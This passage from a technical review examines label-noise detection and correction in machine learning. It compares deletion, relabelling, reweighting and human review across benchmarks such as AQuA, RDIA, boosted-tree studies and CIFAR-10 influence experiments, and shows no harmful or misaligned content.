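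A reversal like this can occur even if every label is right. Suppose that 70% of apps with a certain profile disappear and 30% stay. A logistic regression predicts "removed" for all of them, and the detector flags the 30% that stayed. A model trained only on flagged apps then learns that apps with this profile stay, which is wrong most of the time. The low AUC confirms only that the detector selected apps whose labels contradict the general pattern, which is what it is designed to do. The isolation forest doesn't select apps this way, and its flagged apps show no reversal.

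Two outside tools provide better evidence. VirusTotal scans an app with many antivirus engines, and Quark Engine rates how risky its code looks. At the strictest setting, 19,027 removed apps had detections from at least five engines and a risk rating of moderate or higher. If the flags were unrelated to malware, all three detectors would have flagged about 129 of these apps, but they flagged only 55. Adjusting for the age of the apps made no real difference. The flagged removals are thus less likely than others to be confirmed malware, which fits the idea that some developers withdrew their apps voluntarily. For apps labelled "stable", the outside tools gave no useful signal after adjustment for age.

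So the flags probably carry some information about the labels, but deleting the flagged points still brought no improvement. The points flagged by all three detectors make up less than 1% of the data. Even if all of them were mislabeled, removing so few could hardly change a score averaged over the whole test set.

This set is small mainly because it requires a flag from the isolation forest. The other two detectors have 129,284 flagged apps in common, and the isolation forest flags 5.9% of these, compared with 5.0% of all apps. Its flag is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong, and requiring it excludes most of the apps that the other two both flag. The study did not test deleting all 129,284.

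The larger sets have the opposite problem because they include many apps near the boundary between the two classes. Some of these apps may be mislabeled, but the model needs the correctly labeled ones to place the boundary.

The test labels have the same kinds of errors as the training labels, which can hide an improvement. Of the 7,598 apps flagged by all three detectors, 2,310 are in the test set. The detectors also used the labels of test apps when deciding which training apps to flag. This should have slightly favoured deletion by removing training apps that disagreed with the test data, but deletion still didn't help.

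### The gain that came from the validation set

Flipping the labels that all three detectors flagged did no better. The default settings flipped 3,021 labels and lowered the AUC from 0.7941 to 0.7935. Two stricter isolation-forest settings, one with a wider neighbour vote, flipped more labels. Flipping 11,120 gave an AUC of 0.7942, and flipping 13,395 gave 0.7886.

An earlier version of this experiment had shown a small gain from flipping. The gain disappeared when Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used the same validation apps, with the same labels, in every run. They warn that if a run draws a new validation set, or cleans it along with the training data, a higher score may only mean that the validation examples are easier.

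For example, suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 validation apps wrong, and a detector flags ten of the 300 because their labels contradict their features. Flipping the ten labels leaves 290 errors, so accuracy rises by a percentage point although the model hasn't changed. Deleting the ten apps would have a similar effect. A detector based on a model's predictions is especially likely to inflate accuracy this way, because it flags the examples on which similar models fail.

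### AQuA: four cleaning methods on 17 datasets

Goswami and colleagues designed AQuA to test detection and retraining together, on images, text, tables and time series. They added four types of noise at rates of 0%, 2%, 10% and 40%. They then deleted the flagged examples and trained two or three kinds of classifier on the rest, running 2,400 experiments in total.

The four methods are confident learning, the area under the margin, SimiFeat and CINCER. SimiFeat compares each label with those of the nearest neighbours. CINCER was built to query a human expert about suspicious labels, and it also finds training examples that help explain why each label is suspicious. Finding those examples resembles attribution, but CINCER chooses what to flag in much the same way as the area under the margin.

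The first table shows how well each method detected uniform noise, averaged over the noise rates and classifiers. The score is weighted F1 (out of 100), which averages the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for right labels, weighted by the number of each. The mean covers 16 rows of results because the two versions of CIFAR-10 share a row.

| Detection | Area under the margin | CINCER | Confident learning | SimiFeat |
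|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 45.6 | 76.7 |
| IMDb film reviews | 75.6 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 78.5 |
| Credit card fraud | 75.8 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 78.1 |
| Dry beans | 75.7 | 91.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Crop types | 76.0 | 79.0 | 16.3 | 73.1 |
| Mean of 16 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 53.7 | 78.4 |

The second table shows weighted F1 on the test set after retraining. The first column of scores is for data without added noise, and the others are for data with uniform noise.

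| Retraining | No noise, no cleaning | No cleaning | Area under the margin | CINCER | Confident learning | SimiFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 65.0 | 36.9 | 63.4 |
| IMDb film reviews | 84.9 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 68.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Credit card fraud | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.8 | 99.9 |
| Dry beans | 91.9 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 60.6 | 78.6 |
| Crop types | 39.1 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 36.2 | 7.3 | 37.9 |
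| Mean of 16 | 75.4 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 69.6 |

Across all noise types, SimiFeat ranked first for detection, closely followed by CINCER. The differences between methods shrank after retraining, and only confident learning differed clearly from no cleaning, with worse results. Goswami and colleagues conclude that most of the classifiers were already fairly robust to label noise.

The tables only partly support that explanation. Uniform noise lowered the mean score by 5.7 points and the film-review score by 15.6, so cleaning the data often had room to help. CINCER recovered 1.4 of the 5.7 points on average. Robustness is a better explanation for the fraud data, where noise lowered the score by only 0.1 points.

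Another possible explanation is that the area under the margin flagged almost nothing. A detector that flags nothing would have a weighted F1 of 97.0 at 2% noise, 85.3 at 10% and 45.0 at 40%, for an average of 75.8. The area under the margin scored between 75.0 and 76.0 on 15 of the 16 rows. If it did flag almost nothing, its similarity to no cleaning is weak evidence about whether deletion works. Even the best methods scored only about three points above the 75.8 baseline.

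Confident learning seems to have failed in the opposite way, by flagging most of the crop data. It scored 16.3 at detecting noise there, and flagging every example would have scored 8.3. With no added noise, deleting the examples it flagged reduced the crop classification score from 39.1 to 8.4. The classifiers were weak on this dataset, and a weak classifier disagrees with many correct labels. With the stronger pretrained networks that Li and colleagues used, confident learning was one of the two best methods.

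The test scores are also noisy. On a dataset of whale calls without added noise, the score fell from 68.2 to 34.3 after cleaning with the area under the margin, probably because training runs failed. Averaging over noise rates also makes gains harder to detect, because a method that gains six points at 40% noise and nothing at 2% or 10% gains only two on average. The lack of a significant difference across these datasets therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect at high noise.

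### Later benchmarks

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison that includes self-influence and TracIn. It covers 19 text and tabular datasets and about three million trained models, all either linear models or boosted trees. The labels come from crude rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains a certain word, and between 3% and 50% of them are wrong. The baselines include keeping all the data, deleting points at random, and deleting exactly the mislabeled points (oracle deletion), so the benchmark can separate causes that AQuA can't.

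Oracle deletion consistently improved test loss, even though it left less training data. When George and colleagues chose the settings on a validation set with correct labels, deleting flagged examples also usually helped, although a few detectors did no better than deleting nothing or deleting at random.

The gain disappeared when the validation labels were noisy. The most important setting was the share of examples to delete, from 0% to 90%, and deleting none usually scored best on validation. The same rules had labelled the training and validation sets, so a model's predictions counted as correct when they reproduced the rules' mistakes. The detectors and training data were the same whether or not the validation labels were noisy, so the null result came from the validation labels.

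Someone has to obtain correct labels before choosing a cut-off, which makes automatic deletion less attractive. George and colleagues point out that the correctly labelled examples might be more useful as training data.

They also found that most detectors deleted a larger share of the minority class than of the majority class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* uses an artificial dataset to illustrate this problem. One class makes up 10% of the examples, and each class has five wrong labels. An uncalibrated detector's ten most suspect examples all came from the smaller class, so at least five of them had correct labels. Calibration reduces this problem, and it also improved the models retrained on the 19 datasets from George and colleagues' benchmark.

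Two studies from 2026 suggest that the noise rate and the amount of data matter more than the choice of detector. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) covers two image datasets, three types of noise and several detectors. Deletion improved accuracy by an average of 11.2% at 30% noise and 15.5% at 50%, and the methods differed only slightly. The classifiers were at least 90% accurate without added noise, so they had much more accuracy to regain than most of those in AQuA.

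*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports that the benefit for text depended on the noise rate and the size of the training set. On one collection of texts, filtering raised F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) by only 0.013, but F1 was 0.135 higher than after random deletion. Random deletion must therefore have lowered F1 by about 0.12, probably because the data were scarce. The filter had high debugging value, but almost all of it came from avoiding a loss that leaving the data alone would also have avoided. A more cautious method, based on the model's average confidence during training, deleted 11% of the examples and brought no improvement.

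*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) also found that simpler methods usually outperformed confident learning, though confident learning did much less badly than in AQuA. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, two versions of confident learning found about 91% of the wrong labels by flagging 20% of the data, compared with 93% for the best method. AQuA's poor results for confident learning may therefore depend on its classifiers and settings. Pickler and colleagues assumed that an expert would correct every flagged label, and they did not retrain on the cleaned data, so their benchmark doesn't test AQuA's result on retraining.

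### How to tell the causes apart

A null result can have at least five causes. The data may contain few harmful wrong labels, the model may be robust to them, the detector may flag too few points, deletion may remove useful examples, or the test labels may contain the same errors. After repeated training runs have ruled out chance variation, the most informative experiment is oracle deletion, which removes exactly the examples known to be mislabeled. If this clearly improves the score, the problem lies with the flags. If it doesn't, even a perfect detector would have shown no gain in this setup.

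When oracle deletion helps but deleting the flagged points doesn't, the detector may be flagging too few points, or deletion may be removing useful examples. If there are too few flags, most of them may still be right, and the score should improve as the detector flags more. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen mislabeled points should also help little. If deletion is removing useful examples, the model will often do worse than after deleting random training points. Reviewers can then check the flagged points and restore those with correct labels, and if the score recovers, losing those examples was the problem.

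If oracle deletion doesn't help, reviewers can check a random sample of the training labels to see how many are wrong. When few are wrong, there is little to gain from deleting them, as with Li and colleagues' clean labels.

If many labels are wrong, the model may be robust to them. If so, adding more errors of the same kind should barely lower its score, and oracle deletion should help a less robust model, such as one trained for longer or with weaker regularisation (the penalty on large parameters). George and colleagues found that their linear models usually needed less regularisation after filtering, which suggests that regularisation had been limiting the damage from wrong labels.

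If cleaning the training data doesn't change test accuracy, the model may be robust to the noise that was removed, or errors in the test labels may be masking an improvement. Telling these apart requires correcting a sample of the test labels and scoring the models trained with and without cleaning on that sample. If the cleaned model does better on the corrected labels but not on the recorded ones, cleaning helped and errors in the recorded labels masked the improvement.

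Oracle deletion isn't possible on the Google Play data, so only some of these causes can be checked. The apps flagged by prediction inconsistency included useful examples, since deleting them hurt the model even when the training set stayed the same size. For the apps flagged by all three detectors, the cause could be too few flags, faulty test labels or both. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues propose reviewing some flagged apps by hand to build a corrected test set. The reviewers would need records from Google or the developers, because an app's metadata doesn't show why it disappeared.

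## Correcting flagged labels instead of deleting them

Deleting a flagged point discards the input along with its label. The input, such as a photograph or email, is usually fine even when the label is wrong, so correcting the label recovers a useful example. Ways to keep the input include replacing the label automatically, asking a person to check it, and giving the example less weight in training.

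### What each action does to a flagged point

| Action | If the recorded label is wrong | If the recorded label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the example | Removes the error but loses the input | Loses a correct example |
| Replace the label automatically | Corrects the error or, with three or more classes, may swap it for another | Creates a new error |
| Have a person check it | Corrects the error if the reviewer notices it | Changes nothing, unless the reviewer is mistaken |
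| Reduce the example's weight | Weakens the error | Weakens a correct example |

In the simple two-class model with 10% noise, deletion helps only when precision is above about 30%, and automatic flipping only when it is above 50%. Correction by a perfect reviewer helps at any precision above zero. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues found no clear gain from flipping labels in the Google Play data, where the precision is unknown.

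If flagged points are given less weight instead of being deleted, the effective size in the same model is the square of the difference between the total weight of right labels and the total weight of wrong ones, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example of 10,000 training points and 1,000 flags, halving the weight of the flagged points at 40% precision raises the effective size from 6,400 to 6,747, almost as much as deleting them (6,760). At 20% precision, halving gives 6,410, whereas deletion lowers the effective size to 6,084. For a very slight reduction in weight, the break-even precision is the noise rate itself, so any detector that beats chance helps a little. Reducing weights is therefore safer than deletion when the precision is unknown.

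Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* that Braun and colleagues lowered the weight of medical images with outlying influence scores, and that the resulting models were more accurate and more robust.

Automatically replacing labels can also be worse than deleting examples when a class is rare. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* warns that deletion might remove a minority class from the dataset. Relabelling those examples as the majority class, however, trains the model to predict the majority class for them.

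### How influence-based relabelling works

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, introduced a method called RDIA that replaces labels automatically. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the training data until it converges.
2. Estimate each training example's influence on the total loss over a small validation set with correct labels, and flag the example if its influence is above a cut-off.
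3. Give the flagged examples new labels.
4. Retrain on the relabelled examples together with the rest.

With two classes, the new label is simply the other class. With K classes, the recorded class m gets 0 and every other class k gets a partial label

$$y'_k = \frac{\ln(1-p_m)}{(K-1)\,\ln p_k}$$

where p_k is the probability the trained model gives to class k. Suppose a photograph is labelled "dog", and the model gives 20% to dog, 70% to cat and 10% to bird. The new label is 0 for dog, 0.31 for cat and 0.05 for bird. These values don't add up to 1, because the method isn't trying to find the correct label. Its purpose is to push the model away from the recorded one, and the formula makes the loss on the example change from −ln p_m to −ln(1 − p_m).

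*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) tries to find the correct label by estimating how much each class would reduce validation loss and picking the one with the largest reduction. The paper measures how often the chosen label is the true one, which doesn't show how much a retrained model would improve.

Kong and colleagues prove that relabelling harmful points lowers test loss more than deleting them. If the model gives the recorded label probability q, relabelling changes the example's loss from −ln q to −ln(1 − q). The gradient of the new loss is −q/(1 − q) times the gradient of the old one. Deletion only removes the old gradient, while relabelling also adds one in the opposite direction, so its predicted effect is 1/(1 − q) times that of deletion. The effect is twice as large at q = 50% and ten times as large at q = 90%.

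The proof relies on the influence formula, which is accurate only for small changes to the training data. The guarantee is therefore least reliable where the predicted gain from relabelling is largest. If the model is 99% sure of a recorded label, relabelling supposedly has 100 times the effect of deletion, but that is no longer a small change. The proof also adds up the effects of separate examples as if they were independent, and it assumes that the validation examples come from the same distribution as the test data. With more than two classes, it also treats the loss as −ln(1 − q) throughout retraining, but fixed partial labels match that loss only at the original model's predictions.

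The guarantee applies to harmful points, whether or not their labels are wrong. If deleting a correctly labelled example would lower the loss, the method is designed to give it a wrong label. This is consistent with the 50% threshold for flipping, which assumes a detector that can't distinguish harmful flagged examples from the rest.

### Relabelling compared with deletion and reweighting

Kong and colleagues first tested logistic regression on ten two-class datasets without adding errors. Relabelling gave a lower test loss than deletion on nine datasets and the same loss on the tenth. It also matched or beat UIDS, which keeps each example with a probability based on its influence, an approach similar to reducing the example's weight. Most of the differences were small. On two datasets of advertising clicks, deletion did worse than leaving the data unchanged, but relabelling did not.

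These datasets were supposedly clean, so most of the new labels were probably wrong. Contradictory labels may have made the model less confident, which would lower the loss on its worst mistakes even if its accuracy stayed the same. Kong and colleagues measured only loss in this comparison.

The results for neural networks were mixed. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, relabelling lowered the test loss of a convolutional network from 0.774 to 0.605, while deletion raised it to 0.786. With a smaller network, LeNet, relabelling raised the loss from 1.164 to 1.263. Kong and colleagues attribute the increase to LeNet's poor initial accuracy, which made the harmful points harder to identify.

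The next table shows test loss with added noise for a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The number of relabelled examples (out of 11,684) is in brackets.

| Noise rate | No relabelling | High cut-off | Middle cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025 | 0.024 (6) | 0.021 (71) | 0.090 (530) |
| 20% | 0.257 | 0.044 (1,439) | 0.032 (1,721) | 0.039 (1,804) |
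| 50% | 0.694 | 0.090 (3,626) | 0.052 (4,139) | 0.041 (4,193) |
| 80% | 1.598 | 0.101 (6,140) | 0.047 (6,545) | 0.041 (6,589) |

The low cut-off works best at high noise, but on clean data it nearly quadruples the loss. On three other two-class problems, the loss after deletion or UIDS rose with the noise rate, while the loss after relabelling barely changed. Relabelling worked less well for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the influence estimates were too inaccurate to find all the wrong labels.

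At 80% noise most of the recorded labels are wrong, so only the validation labels can show which digit is which. Relabelling also depends heavily on them at 40% noise, where it lowered the test loss from 0.522 to 0.085 with 1,000 validation examples but only to 0.343 with 100. With 100 examples the validation loss was 0.068, far below the test loss, so the relabelling had largely overfitted the validation set. UIDS reached a test loss of 0.241 with 1,000 examples and 0.493 with 100. None of the baselines trains only on the validation examples, although doing so might work well on such an easy problem.

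Influence estimates took 7–9 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, so Kong and colleagues also tested a version that uses training loss to choose which examples to relabel. This version can be compared with a method that ignores high-loss examples, although it is not an attribution method. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

| Noise rate | Ordinary training | High-loss examples ignored | High-loss examples relabelled |
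|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| 40% | 55.6% | 70.9% | 77.3% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 62.8% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 16.9% | 20.3% | 25.4% |

Relabelling was 4–6 points better than ignoring the flagged examples at every noise rate. These figures are averages over the last ten of 200 passes through the data, so part of the gain over ordinary training may come from preventing late memorisation. On Clothing1M, a set of shop photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the method reached 69.6%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training and 69.4% for the best competing method.

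*InfFeed* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller advantage for the influence-based version in an outside comparison on six text datasets covering hate speech, stance, irony and sarcasm. The influence-based version beat UIDS by 0.01–0.03 in F1 on both hate-speech sets and one stance set, but did slightly worse on the irony set and the other stance set. A BERT language model fine-tuned on the original labels beat both methods on all six datasets, so the choice of model mattered more than how the harmful points were handled.

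### Checking and correcting labels in boosted trees

Brophy and colleagues simulated a reviewer correcting training labels for gradient-boosted decision trees, the type of model used for the Google Play data. They used 22 tabular datasets and four software packages. In each dataset they corrupted 40% of the training labels, ranked the examples, and corrected any corrupted labels among the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 30%. Even a perfect ranking could place only three-quarters of the errors in the top 30%.

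The influence methods ranked each example by its estimated harm to a validation set, a random tenth of the test data. One of them, BoostIn, adapts TracIn to trees. Each tree sorts examples into groups called leaves and gives every leaf a value. BoostIn estimates how much a training example shifted its leaf's value, and counts the effect on a validation example only if the two share that leaf. LeafInfSP adapts influence functions in a similar way. Two others, TREX and TreeSim, rely on how often two examples share a leaf.

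BoostIn and LeafInfSP found the most errors, but ranking by training loss found almost as many. The methods differed more when Brophy and colleagues retrained on the corrected data and measured performance on the rest of the test set. BoostIn and LeafInfSP ranked highest for loss and AUC, while TREX and TreeSim tended to do better for accuracy. Ranking by training loss did not come first on any of the three measures. The errors it found seem not to have been the ones whose correction helped most.

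These are average ranks, so they don't show how large the differences were. The influence methods also had access to correct validation labels, which the loss ranking did not use.

Leave-one-out retraining did poorly across the paper's experiments, even though it measures the effect of a single deletion exactly. Removing one example can change how the trees split the data, and these changes don't add up predictably across many examples.

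Banerjee and colleagues had a model label new text, then used influence to find the examples that appeared to harm predictions on a validation set. Annotators rechecked only those examples, and the process was repeated until none remained. They had to correct only about one example in a thousand, and the final model performed almost as well as one trained entirely on human labels. Most of the model's labels must have been right already, or wrong in ways that had little effect on the final model.

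### Fewer label errors but a worse model

In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both the share of labels still wrong after automatic correction and the F1 of a model trained on the corrected data. F1 is averaged over classes, out of 100, on a test set with clean labels. They tested five correctors, none of them an attribution method, on 18 noisy training sets. The labels in 17 of these sets came from automatic pipelines, including language models from 2024 that probably made far more mistakes than current ones would.

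Their own corrector, CANOLA, trains one network on examples whose labels look reliable and uses it to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. It then trains on all the data while allowing for these errors, blends the network's predictions with the recorded labels, and repeats the process. Blending worked better than replacing labels outright. On satellite images labelled by a language model, replacement cut the error rate from 35.9% to 28.7%, and blending cut it to 21.2%. F1 rose from 62.5 to 69.1 with replacement and to 77.4 with blending.

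CANOLA lowered the error rate on all 18 sets, but F1 fell on four of them. The largest drops were on OrganAMNIST, a set of medical scans showing 11 organs:

| OrganAMNIST labels from | Corrector | Wrong labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervised classifier | None | 17.9% | 86.8 |
| | DOCTA (neighbour vote) | 14.8% | 87.1 |
| | CANOLA | 14.8% | 82.7 |
| Semi-supervised learning | None | 27.6% | 80.4 |
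| | SELC (early predictions) | 25.9% | 82.3 |
| | CANOLA | 21.5% | 75.1 |

DOCTA and CANOLA left the same share of wrong labels in the first set, but the resulting models differed by more than four points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it matters which examples a method corrects. A corrector might fix 300 labels in a common class but move 100 correct examples out of a rare one. This would lower the error rate, but it could also lower an F1 score that counts every class equally.

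The label error rate fell in 78 of the 90 combinations of five correctors and the training sets, but F1 also fell in 28 of those 78. Only six of these F1 drops were larger than one point. The smaller drops may be chance, since the paper gives F1 scores of 82.3 and 83.2 for what appears to be the same CANOLA run on news articles. The two measures agreed more often when correction added errors, with F1 falling in ten of those 11 combinations. For example, DOCTA raised the error rate on one set of questions from 40% to 48%, and F1 fell by about four points.

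*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) also found that correction helped on news articles. Its best corrector raised accuracy from 71.2% to 75.5%, and two versions of DOCTA raised it to 73.1% and 73.4%.

Automatic correction is least useful when the errors follow a consistent rule, like those Larson and Leach found in RVL-CDIP. Replacing labels with the predictions of a model that has learned the rule would leave most of these errors in place.

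### How often reviewers are wrong

In the experiments of Koh and Liang and of Brophy and colleagues, the simulated reviewers never make mistakes, because the experimenters know which labels they changed. A real reviewer has to judge each example, and flagged examples are often ambiguous.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied 1,892 ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Choosing images this way finds wrong labels about as well as ranking them by the classifiers' average confidence in the label. Of the images with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a reviewer could reasonably prefer a different label.

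Guo also tested an annotator on 30 images whose correct labels were known. The annotator accepted 29% of the wrong labels and rejected none of the correct ones. The sample was small, but larger human relabelling efforts also produce conflicting results. Two relabellings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. One found 11.1% of the labels wrong and the other 15.7%, which implies that both found the label wrong for only about 6% of images. Two vision-language models did worse than the human annotator in another of Guo's checks. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the models found errors in only 4% of labels, while the annotator found errors in 10%.

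Error rates vary a lot between tasks. *CHEF* (2021), which uses influence to choose labels for people to clean, cites error rates of 3–5%, and sometimes up to 30%, for manual labelling of medical images. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), trained annotators checked automatically extracted examples and lost $3 for each mistake a colleague caught. New annotators still found errors in 11% of the examples sampled after the first round and 2.5% of those sampled after the last.

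These rates can be added to the simple two-class model. With 1,000 flags at 40% precision, a reviewer who misses 29% of wrong labels but never rejects a correct one raises the effective size to 7,341, compared with 7,744 for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer instead misjudges 30% of both the right and the wrong labels, the effective size is only 6,724, slightly less than after deleting every flagged example. A reviewer who is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong labels helps only if the flags' precision is higher than the reviewer's error rate.

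Asking several people can reduce the problem. *CHEF* simulates three annotators who are each wrong 5% of the time and takes the majority vote, which would be wrong only 0.7% of the time if their mistakes were independent. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same annotator repeatedly brings similar benefits. Its calculation treats mistakes as random, though the paper acknowledges that they also depend on the annotator's biases and the difficulty of the data. For example, someone who mistakes a husky for a wolf will probably do so again, and a colleague may make the same mistake.

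Reviewer error can also change which detector looks best. Pickler and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling can introduce new errors, but argue that these wouldn't change their ranking of detectors if they were independent of the detector. The errors may, however, depend on the detector. A detector that flags mostly blurred or borderline images gives the reviewer harder decisions, so it could lead to fewer successful corrections than an equally precise detector that flags obvious mistakes.

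## Whether detection scores predict the gain

To measure the effect of deletion, researchers must retrain the model for each detector they compare. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared 66 ways of scoring training examples on eight tasks with ten random seeds, which takes 5,280 retrainings for a single language model. Counting the known wrong labels each method finds requires no retraining, so many papers report only that count. The count is a useful substitute only if detectors that find more wrong labels also lead to better models.

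### Missed errors as a measure of benefit

Pickler and colleagues state the assumption openly in their 2025 benchmark. Each method flags a share of the data equal to the noise rate, and an expert then corrects every flagged label without making mistakes. The only wrong labels left are those the method missed, so the benchmark scores each method by its false negative rate:

$$\text{FNR} = \frac{\text{missed wrong labels}}{\text{all wrong labels}} = \frac{\text{noise rate after cleaning}}{\text{noise rate before cleaning}}$$

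A perfect method has a false negative rate (FNR) of 0, and random flagging at 20% noise has an FNR of about 0.8. Because there are as many flags as wrong labels, precision and recall both equal 1 − FNR. Fixing the number of flags also allows a fair comparison between methods that would normally use different cut-offs.

The simple two-class model supports this assumption. After correction, n examples have an effective size of n(1 − 2h × FNR)², where h is the original noise rate and FNR is the share of errors the method misses. With 10,000 examples and 20% noise, a method that misses 30% of the errors leaves an effective size of 7,744, and one that misses 10% leaves 9,216. Deleting the flagged points instead of correcting them keeps the methods in the same order, because a method that finds more wrong labels discards fewer right ones. But in this example, deletion makes the data worse than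 before if the FNR is above about 66%, and the FNR alone doesn't show where that threshold lies.

The model's weak point is that it treats all wrong labels as equally harmful. Brophy and colleagues' simulated reviewer was also perfect, yet the loss ranking, which nearly matched the best influence methods at finding errors, never came first after retraining. Automatic correction can further weaken the link between detection scores and the gain. Nguyen and colleagues' two correctors left equally many labels wrong but led to quite different models. The FNR is a good measure of how efficiently a method uses a reviewer's time, but it predicts the model's improvement less reliably.

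### Precision and accuracy on CIFAR-10

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured both precision and the effect of deletion for the same rankings. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% uniform noise and set aside 5,000 trusted photographs with correct labels. They used three attribution methods to estimate how each training example affected the model on the trusted photographs: TracIn, GradSim (which compares gradients only at the end of training) and LiSSA (which approximates the inverse Hessian in the influence formula).

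Each method's target could be the loss on the trusted photographs, the target logit (the model's raw score for the correct class), or the hard margin (the target logit minus the highest score among the other classes). For each ranking, Li, Zhao and colleagues deleted the 10% of training examples rated most harmful, then retrained from scratch. The table gives averages over three seeds. Its last three rows are controls, two of which measure only how similar a training photograph is to the trusted ones.

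| Method | Target | Precision in top 10% | Detection AUC | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Target logit | 83% | 0.72 | +3.20 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 78% | 0.74 | +2.21 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 70% | 0.60 | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Trusted loss | 65% | 0.76 | +1.40 |
| TracIn | Trusted loss | 54% | 0.50 | +1.06 |
| GradSim | Hard margin | 51% | 0.64 | +0.24 |
| GradSim | Trusted loss | 51% | 0.65 | +0.62 |
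| LiSSA | Target logit | 49% | 0.64 | +0.11 |
| GradSim | Target logit | 39% | 0.60 | −0.45 |
| Feature similarity | | 22% | 0.53 | −2.70 |
| Gradient-kernel similarity | | 21% | 0.48 | −2.01 |
| Random | | 20% | 0.50 | −1.67 |

Precision predicted the change in accuracy very well here. The rank correlation between them was 0.96, where 1 would mean that the methods rank in the same order on both. An extra 10 percentage points of precision came with roughly 0.8 points more accuracy.

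The results also give a rough estimate of the break-even precision. Deletion lowered accuracy at 39% precision and raised it slightly at 49%. When Li, Zhao and colleagues deleted only 5% of the data, deletion began to raise accuracy somewhere between 53% and 63% precision. For ten classes and 20% noise, the simple model predicts a threshold of about 54% in both cases. The accuracy changes varied by around a point between seeds, so the experiment can't locate the threshold precisely, but the prediction is roughly consistent with the results.

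The AUC predicted the gain less well, with a rank correlation of 0.69. TracIn aimed at the trusted loss had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, but 54% of its top-ranked tenth had wrong labels, and deleting that tenth helped. Many of the other wrong labels must have been near the bottom of its ranking. These lower the AUC, but how far below the top tenth they rank doesn't change which examples are deleted.

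Precision measured at one depth can also be a poor guide to the gain from deleting at another. GradSim aimed at the target logit had a precision of 99.5% in its top 1%, the joint highest of any method, but deleting its top 10% lowered accuracy. For TracIn with the same target, precision fell from 97% in the top 1% to 92% in the top 5% and 83% in the top 10%. Deleting these fractions changed accuracy by −1.57, +1.45 and +3.20 points, respectively. The 10% deletion was less precise than the 1% deletion but removed far more wrong labels.

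Deleting 1% of the examples lowered accuracy for all 12 rankings. Random deletion lost 2.58 points, more than it lost when it removed ten times as many examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues blame instability at the very top of each ranking, but that can't explain why random deletion did so badly. Losing 450 random photographs out of 45,000 should make almost no difference. The experiment had only one retraining run per seed, so variation between runs may have affected all the 1% results. The nine attribution rankings still did 0.5–1.8 points better than random deletion.

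### What an attribution score estimates

Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that attribution methods often disagree because they estimate different effects, even when each estimate is accurate. They define an example's influence through three choices:

- **Behaviour:** what to measure about the model, such as its loss on a test photograph.
- **Intervention:** what to do to the training example, such as deleting it or giving it more weight.
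- **Training process:** how the model responds, for example by taking one more training step or by retraining from scratch.

The influence is the average of B(θ′) − B(θ) over any randomness in training, where B is the behaviour, and θ and θ′ are the model's parameters before and after the intervention and training process.

When applied to the trusted loss, TracIn estimates how that loss would change if one example got extra weight over a series of small training steps from saved checkpoints. The deletion experiment instead measures how test accuracy changes after removing 4,500 examples at once and retraining the model from scratch. TracIn could therefore estimate its own effect perfectly and still mispredict the effect of deletion.

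Li, Zhao and colleagues used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could calculate the effects accurately, to test how much each choice changes the ranking. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the behaviour from the loss to the correct-class logit gave a τ of 0.41. Changing the intervention from deletion to extra weight gave 0.98 when the weight was tiny and 0.77 when it was large. Changing the training process from one step to full re-optimisation (approximated with the inverse Hessian) gave only 0.04.

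This matters for the proxy because all three choices affect whether an example is harmful, but none affects whether its label is wrong.

A poor detection score may also be due to the choice of target rather than the method. Switching TracIn's target from the trusted loss to the target logit raised its precision from 54% to 83% and tripled the accuracy gain, possibly because the loss has a very small gradient on photographs the model already classifies confidently, so a few difficult photographs dominate the score. The trusted photographs contribute more evenly when the target is the logit. But the same switch reduced LiSSA's precision from 65% to 49%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested language models, where the best target depended on which part of the answer was corrupted.

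### Eight language tasks

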